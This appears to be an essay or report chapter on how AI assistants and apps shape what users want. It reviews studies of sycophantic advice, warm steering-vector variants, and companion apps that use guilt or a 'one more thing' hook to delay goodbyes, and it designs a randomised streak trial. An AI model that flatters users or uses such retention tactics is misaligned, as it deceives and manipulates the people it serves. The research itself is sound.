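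The two assistants in the third experiment differed more than the word "sycophantic" suggests. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives their instructions. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No group talked to a balanced assistant, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The experiment therefore shows that people preferred the agreeable assistant to one that condemned their actions, but it can't show how a balanced assistant would have compared.

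Nobody knew who had been right in the real quarrels. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the critical assistant may have persuaded them to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The imagined disputes are less realistic, but they partly avoid this problem because Reddit readers had judged who was in the wrong.

Many participants described the agreeable assistant as objective, fair or honest. If a user wants an impartial opinion and mistakes flattery for one, her high rating rests on a false belief, as does a learner's pride in a streak that she thinks has made her fluent. A user who wants comfort and knows she is getting it has made no such mistake.

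### Whether a label protects people

In one of the experiments on imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Both groups received the same AI-written text. Participants who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less, rated it lower and were less inclined to return for more advice. But agreeable advice changed both groups' judgement of the dispute by about the same amount.

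The label revealed who had written the advice but not that it was biased. A more useful warning would tell users that the assistant tends to take their side. Participants in the live conversations did learn that the researchers had set the assistant to agree or disagree with them, but only after answering the questions. Asking the questions again at that point would show whether the explanation undid the effect. The explanation might help, because the agreeable advice had more influence on people who thought its source was objective.

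Disclosure matters more when a seller has paid for an assistant's product recommendation. Researchers could randomly vary whether the advice favours the seller and whether shoppers are told about the payment. Suppose 25% of people choose a certain pair of headphones after impartial advice and 40% after advice that favours the seller (these figures are invented). If a notice about the payment lowers the share to 26%, it protects shoppers almost completely. If the share only falls to 39%, most of the extra buyers either failed to correct for the bias or liked the headphones enough not to care. Showing buyers an impartial comparison and then offering a free exchange would help separate these two groups.

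The research on defaults suggests another remedy, having people spell out their preferences first. An assistant could ask a shopper what matters to her before it mentions any product, and a user who has quarrelled with her sister could write down how her sister would describe the quarrel before asking the assistant who was right.

### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

People usually want more of what they like, but psychologists who study addiction have found that someone can keep wanting a thing while enjoying it less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in conversations with AI.

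Researchers made five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding a fixed adjustment, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity and varying its strength. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

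In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points because people tired of the warm versions and grew fonder of the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed throughout. A company that compared the versions on the first day would have overestimated how much people would like the warm ones a month later.

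Attachment, by contrast, grew. Every week participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and this sadness rose over the month, more steeply with the warm versions. Those who had used a warm version also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about six points compared with those who had used a cold one. But warmth had no detectable effect on participants' emotional health, loneliness or social connections.

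This fits the idea that warm assistants create demand that enjoyment does not explain, but sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access. People can feel sad when a holiday ends without wanting to extend it.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by how their liking and wanting had changed.

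| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |

The 23% who liked the assistant less but wanted it more are not necessarily becoming dependent, because if everyone's ratings drifted at random, about a quarter of people would land in each row. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. Half of the participants discussed personal matters and half discussed politics. When the researchers compared warm personal conversations with cold political ones, the difference was one more person in every 11.

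OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, published in 2025, in which 981 people used text or voice versions of ChatGPT for different kinds of conversation. Participants who used ChatGPT most each day tended to be lonelier, socialise less and depend on it more. But the researchers assigned the kind of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Kirk and colleagues' results on warmth do not have this problem, because participants did not choose how warm their assistant was.

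### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Unlike people closing a video app, some users of companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, say goodbye before they leave, and this gives the software a chance to reply. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six such apps responded to 1,200 farewells at the end of short automated conversations. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were attempts to delay the departure, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, never did this.

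The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and choose a farewell message to send. The chatbot replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, all of which kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Participants who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 16 seconds and 0.2 messages after the friendly goodbye.

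Enjoyment did not explain the difference. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing made participants more curious but did not make them expect more pleasure from continuing. Some of the other replies kept people writing by making them angry. In 75% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user said again that they wanted to leave, and many people seem to have stayed out of politeness. A company that counted messages would have recorded all these messages as engagement.

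The extra time was usually less than two minutes in a paid study, so it is weak evidence about long-term use. The audit also does not establish whether the companies wrote these tactics into their apps or the models learned them in training. A system rewarded for longer conversations could learn them without anyone asking for them.

Some of these tactics may drive customers away. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the same farewells to another 1,137 people, those who saw a needy or controlling reply were much more likely to say they would stop using the app. The promise of one more thing, the tactic that held people longest, had no such effect, although people recognised it as somewhat manipulative. An off switch like the one the EU proposes for some interactions with AI would help only users who realised there was something to turn off.

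### Ratings at the time and regret afterwards

To see how often such problems arise outside experiments, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used software to classify the conversations so nobody had to read them. The software looked for three risks: that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make her moral judgements for her, or take over decisions that ought to express her own values.

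Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and apparently sent the assistant's words unchanged.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. When the researchers tested a preference model on artificial examples, it also sometimes favoured the riskier reply, even though its developer had trained it to favour honest and harmless replies.

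Ratings differed when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs still received more thumbs-ups than average, presumably because the users did not know the beliefs were false. Conversations in which users had apparently acted or judged against their own values received far fewer. Some users sent a message the assistant had written, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

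The low ratings in these cases are less informative than they look, because the software identified the cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give poor ratings. A user who regretted a message a week later might never have told the assistant, so the study probably missed many cases. It also had only one rating per conversation and could not show how the same person would have rated a different reply. To find out whether approval lasts, a company could ask a random sample of users about the same advice on the day they receive it and again a month later.

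### When people really want warmth

None of this shows that people are wrong to want a warm or agreeable assistant. Someone whose partner has just left may want sympathy rather than an assessment of her faults. Users are also often right, and an assistant that disagreed with them for the sake of balance would be less accurate and less pleasant. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people liked a moderately warm version best over the month as a whole, and in the largest group liking and wanting rose together.

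The lack of any measurable health benefit is not decisive either. People can have good reasons for spending a month reading detective novels, even though few would expect it to improve their scores on a depression questionnaire.

The same goes for letting an assistant decide things. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and they do not treat deference as harmful in itself. A driver who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has a satnav has lost a skill, but she still controls where she goes. Somebody who hates writing condolence letters may be just as content to let an assistant draft one, as long as it expresses what she feels.

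To show that users want agreement itself, researchers would first have to separate being agreed with from being right. They could compare two equally friendly assistants, one that always takes the user's side in a dispute and one that does so only when independent readers agree with the user. Some users whom the readers judged to be in the wrong might prefer the first assistant. If they prefer it only while they think it is impartial, they wanted a fair opinion and mistook agreement for one. If they still prefer it after learning that it always sides with the user, they probably wanted support.

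An assistant could also ask users at the start of a conversation whether they want comfort, practical help or criticism, and later ask whether they were glad of their choice. Since people may not know what they prefer until they have tried it, they should first spend some weeks with a candid assistant and some with a warm one, in random order. If a user then regularly asked for comfort after a bad day and criticism before a job interview, that would show that she wanted each for a reason.

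## An experiment that combines the tests

A single trial can combine a removal test, a random default, an honest explanation and a real price. Suppose an AI assistant with several million users is about to add a streak for daily check-ins. The assistant, the trial and its results are invented.

### The trial

1. New users say what they want from the assistant and how often they expect to use it. The company then assigns them at random to three groups: one never sees a streak, one has it on by default, and one has it off by default.
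2. After eight weeks, the company withdraws the streak from a random half of each streak group.
3. After 12 weeks, researchers ask everyone whether they are glad to have used the assistant as much as they did. They then explain how the streak worked, including which versions the company tried and how much each one raised use.
4. Each user names the most she would pay to have a streak for the next month. As in the pricing method of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, a randomly drawn price decides whether she gets it. Prices run from −$5 to $5, so someone who would accept a streak only if the company paid her $2 can answer −$2.

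A random half of users also name a price before they read the explanation, so the company can measure how much the explanation changes their answer. To study social pressure, the company randomly picks some circles of friends and lets the members see each other's streaks. These members also say what they would pay for nobody in their circle to have a streak.

Researchers should count only days when a user asks the assistant to do something. If tapping to save the streak counted as use, the streak would raise use by definition.

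| Result | Reading it supports | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| The streak raises use, which falls back to the no-streak level after withdrawal | The reward bought the use | Little about the cause, but only the prices show whether users liked the bargain |
| Use stays high after withdrawal, and users approve of it before and after the explanation | Users discovered a taste | **Ambiguous:** the streak may have changed their taste instead |
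| Use stays high after withdrawal, but users would rather use the assistant less | Habit without approval | **Partly ambiguous:** some may only be saying what they think they should |
| Many more people have a streak when it starts on, and those who follow the default would pay about nothing for it | Users followed the default | **Ambiguous** if the average hides people who love it and people who hate it |
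| Use rises only where friends can see the streak, and users would pay for the whole circle to lose it | Social pressure | Little, if the company carries out some of these choices |
| Use falls below the no-streak level after withdrawal | Crowding out | **Ambiguous:** users may be annoyed at losing the streak |
| The streak changes nothing | Users do not care about it | **Ambiguous:** streaks in other apps may already have the same effect |

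Real results would mix these patterns. Suppose that on a typical day in week 12, the assistant is used by 40% of people who never saw a streak, 50% of those who had it on by default throughout, and 44% of those who lost it. Six of the ten extra points then depend on the streak still being there, and four remain after it is removed. The answers and prices can suggest whether those four points are mostly taste or mostly habit, but the trial cannot identify which users account for them.

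To separate a discovered taste from a changed one, the company could add a group that gets friendly reminders instead of a streak, with the reminders tuned to bring people back as often as the streak does. If both groups keep using the assistant equally after the reminders and streak stop, experience with it was probably enough to explain the continued use. If only the streak group keeps using it, the streak itself probably added something. The comparison is imperfect because reminders and streaks may bring back different people.

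Prices can also reveal something about people who follow the default, even though nobody can pick them out individually. Suppose 80% keep the streak when it starts on and would pay $0.90 for it on average, while 35% turn it on when it starts off and would pay $2. If the consistent choosers who want a streak value it equally under both defaults, the average value to the 45% who follow the default is

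(0.80 × $0.90 − 0.35 × $2) / 0.45 ≈ $0.04

Researchers can do the same subtraction with the share of people who name more than $3, or less than −$3, to check whether an average near zero comes from strong feelings on both sides cancelling out.

### How many users the trial needs

Let p be the share of people who use the assistant on a given day and d the difference the researchers want to detect. The number of users needed in each arm of the trial is roughly

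n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d² ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For a 5-point difference around 40%, p(1 − p) is 0.24 and d² is 0.0025, so

n ≈ 16 × 0.24 / 0.0025 = 1,536

or about 1,540 users per arm.

This is enough only if the streak changes the average for the whole arm by five points. Suppose it raises use by five points among people who have it. If it is on by default and 80% keep it, the average rises by four points and each arm needs 2,400 users. If it is off by default and only 35% turn it on, the average rises by 1.75 points and each arm needs about 12,500. Measuring the streak's effect on use therefore takes far fewer users in the group that has it by default, and the other group is mainly useful for learning who wants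 it.

Measuring effects within subgroups takes many more users. To find a 5-point effect among the 10% of users who live alone, the trial would need about 15,400 people per arm, unless it specifically recruited such users. Showing that an effect differs between groups is harder still, because researchers must subtract one uncertain estimate from another. If half the users are under 30, detecting a 5-point gap between the effects on younger and older users takes four times the original sample, or about 6,100 per arm. Detecting a 2.5-point gap takes 16 times the original sample. Researchers who test ten unrelated subgroups at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so they should name the few subgroups they care about in advance.

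### Changing the design for a recommender

Everyone with a streak sees much the same counter, but two people with the same recommender may see entirely different videos. The company would therefore randomise which ranking rule each person gets, and the experiment would measure the rule's average effect, not the effect of any particular video. To compare tastes, researchers would have to show everyone the same selection of videos at the start and again at the end.

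Withdrawing a recommender is also a less clean test than withdrawing a counter, because the company has to replace it with some other feed and people still follow the accounts they followed under the old one.

One user's feed can affect another's too. Friends send each other videos, and software trained on everybody's clicks carries the influence of one arm into the other. The company could assign whole communities to one feed or the other and train a separate copy of the recommender for each arm. But members of a community resemble each other, so each extra member adds less information. If communities have m members and the correlation between members is ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of

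1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 members per cluster and a correlation of only 0.02 within clusters, the design effect is 1.98, so the trial needs about 3,050 users per arm instead of 1,540. Even then, a trial on a small part of the platform would not show what creators would make if everyone's feed changed.

European privacy rules complicate the random default. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), advises platforms to present their recommender options equally and not to nudge people towards one based on profiling. Switching on the profiled feed for a random half of users would be hard to reconcile with that advice. Researchers could instead make everyone choose between two equally prominent options, with the order randomised. The EDPB also says platforms should stop collecting data for profiling while a user has the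 non-profiled option active, which is another reason to measure tastes with a shared selection of videos.

### Threats to the result

People may give the answers they think researchers want. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth (2018) measured this by telling some participants that they expected high responses and others that they expected low ones. Across 11 standard tasks, the two groups' responses differed by about 0.13 standard deviations on average. For a yes-or-no question that 40% of people answer yes, that is about six percentage points, which is more than the effect this trial is meant to detect. The explanation in week 12 is especially risky, because participants who are told how a company hooked its users may feel expected to disapprove. Real prices and a neutral script help reduce this risk.

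Dropout harms the survey more than the usage records, because someone who leaves the assistant can be counted as not using it, but their survey answer is missing. The Peruvian trial of streak messages had this problem with its final test, which few pupils took. Suppose 80% of each arm answer the question about approval, and 45% of those with a streak say they are glad, compared with 40% of those without. Depending on what the missing people think, the share of the whole arm who are glad could be anywhere from 36% to 56% with the streak and from 32% to 52% without it, so the apparent advantage could disappear or reverse.

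Users in different arms can also affect each other. David Holtz and colleagues ran two versions of a pricing experiment on Airbnb, one that assigned fees to individual listings and one that assigned them to clusters of similar listings. They attributed about a fifth of the effect in the first version to interference, which arises when guests put off by a more expensive listing book a cheaper one from the other arm. In the streak trial, someone without a counter may hear a friend boast about hers and start counting days herself, which would make the streak's effect look too small.

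Twelve weeks may be too short. Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang (2015) found that Google users who saw poor ads gradually learned to ignore ads in general, so short experiments missed part of the harm from showing them. Google later halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. Regret about a streak could build up just as slowly, and a person with an 80-day streak has much less to lose than one with a 300-day streak.

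Novelty mainly distorts the early weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first found warm AI assistants much more engaging than cold ones, but most of the difference disappeared within a month. A new streak may be fun for a fortnight, and removing it may annoy people for about as long. Comparing week 9 with week 12, and checking again after six months, would show which effects were fading.

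### Who could run it

The company can best run the trial because it controls the feature and can keep a holdout group, a random set of users who do not get it. Twitter kept such a group on a chronological feed from 2016. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022) used this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, to study how algorithmic ranking affected the reach of politicians' tweets. But companies rarely publish such comparisons, and they have little reason to publish one showing that people use a feature out of habit without approving of it.

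Outside researchers can change some features through a browser extension, as Piccardi and colleagues did when they reordered posts on X. An extension could hide a streak on the assistant's website, but it could not change the phone app or stop the app's notifications. People willing to install one may also not be typical users.

Researchers now have less access to other platform data. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) recounts that X ended free data access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. She asks who will be able to check whether the default time limits that Meta has agreed to introduce for American teenagers are working.

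Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers another route by letting vetted researchers request unpublished data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists the results of A/B tests, which are companies' own randomised comparisons, among the data they can request, along with individual users' histories of what they saw and did. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing a request. But researchers can't use Article 40 to make a company run a trial, so they would depend on one having already tested its streak.

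They would also have to connect the request to a systemic risk. Such risks include serious harm to people's mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so a study of compulsive use could qualify more easily than a study only of what users want.

The route has produced little so far. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and were refused the following February. Their application failed five of seven conditions, as they explain in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). They could not prove that they worked at universities because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator, which decides on applications for TikTok data. They advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

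National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained data. In a keynote summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had still approved no applications by 16 September. Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Bruns reports that these remain superficial, so applicants often have to guess what to ask for.

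AI assistants have only just come under these rules. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and gave it until January 2027 to meet the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU and its European base is in Ireland, according to Rijo (2026), *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. Requests for its data will therefore go to the Irish regulator that handles most of the other large services. A smaller assistant, such as a companion app with two million users, would not have to share data under Article 40.

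### Creating a preference in order to study it

If the streak works, the trial will leave some participants with a habit or a taste they would not otherwise have, and explaining how they got it may not remove it. For a week in 2012, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University changed how much emotional content 689,003 people saw in their feeds, without asking them. After an outcry, the journal that published the study expressed concern that participants might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

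One defence of the streak trial is that the company was going to give everyone a streak anyway, so randomising it exposes fewer people and shows its effects. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. That objection is hard to justify if nobody knows which policy is better. But the defence works only if both options are acceptable. It does not cover a streak that researchers design to be as hard as possible to give up, or one that a company keeps running after early results show that it makes people lose sleep. The researchers should decide before the trial what evidence of harm would end it.

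Telling participants everything at the start might change how they respond, so the company could begin by telling them only that features will differ between users and change over time, that they can turn off the streak or leave whenever they like, and that a full explanation will follow. It may be able to disclose more, since experiments on defaults found that disclosure hardly weakened the effect of defaults. The trial should exclude all children, and adults who turn to the assistant in a crisis.

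Participants' approval at the end cannot justify the trial, because the streak may have produced that approval too. Before the trial starts, researchers could describe it in full, including its possible lasting effects, to people who will not take part, and ask whether they would agree to join. If most would refuse, participants' gratitude in week 12 is not a good reason to run the trial.
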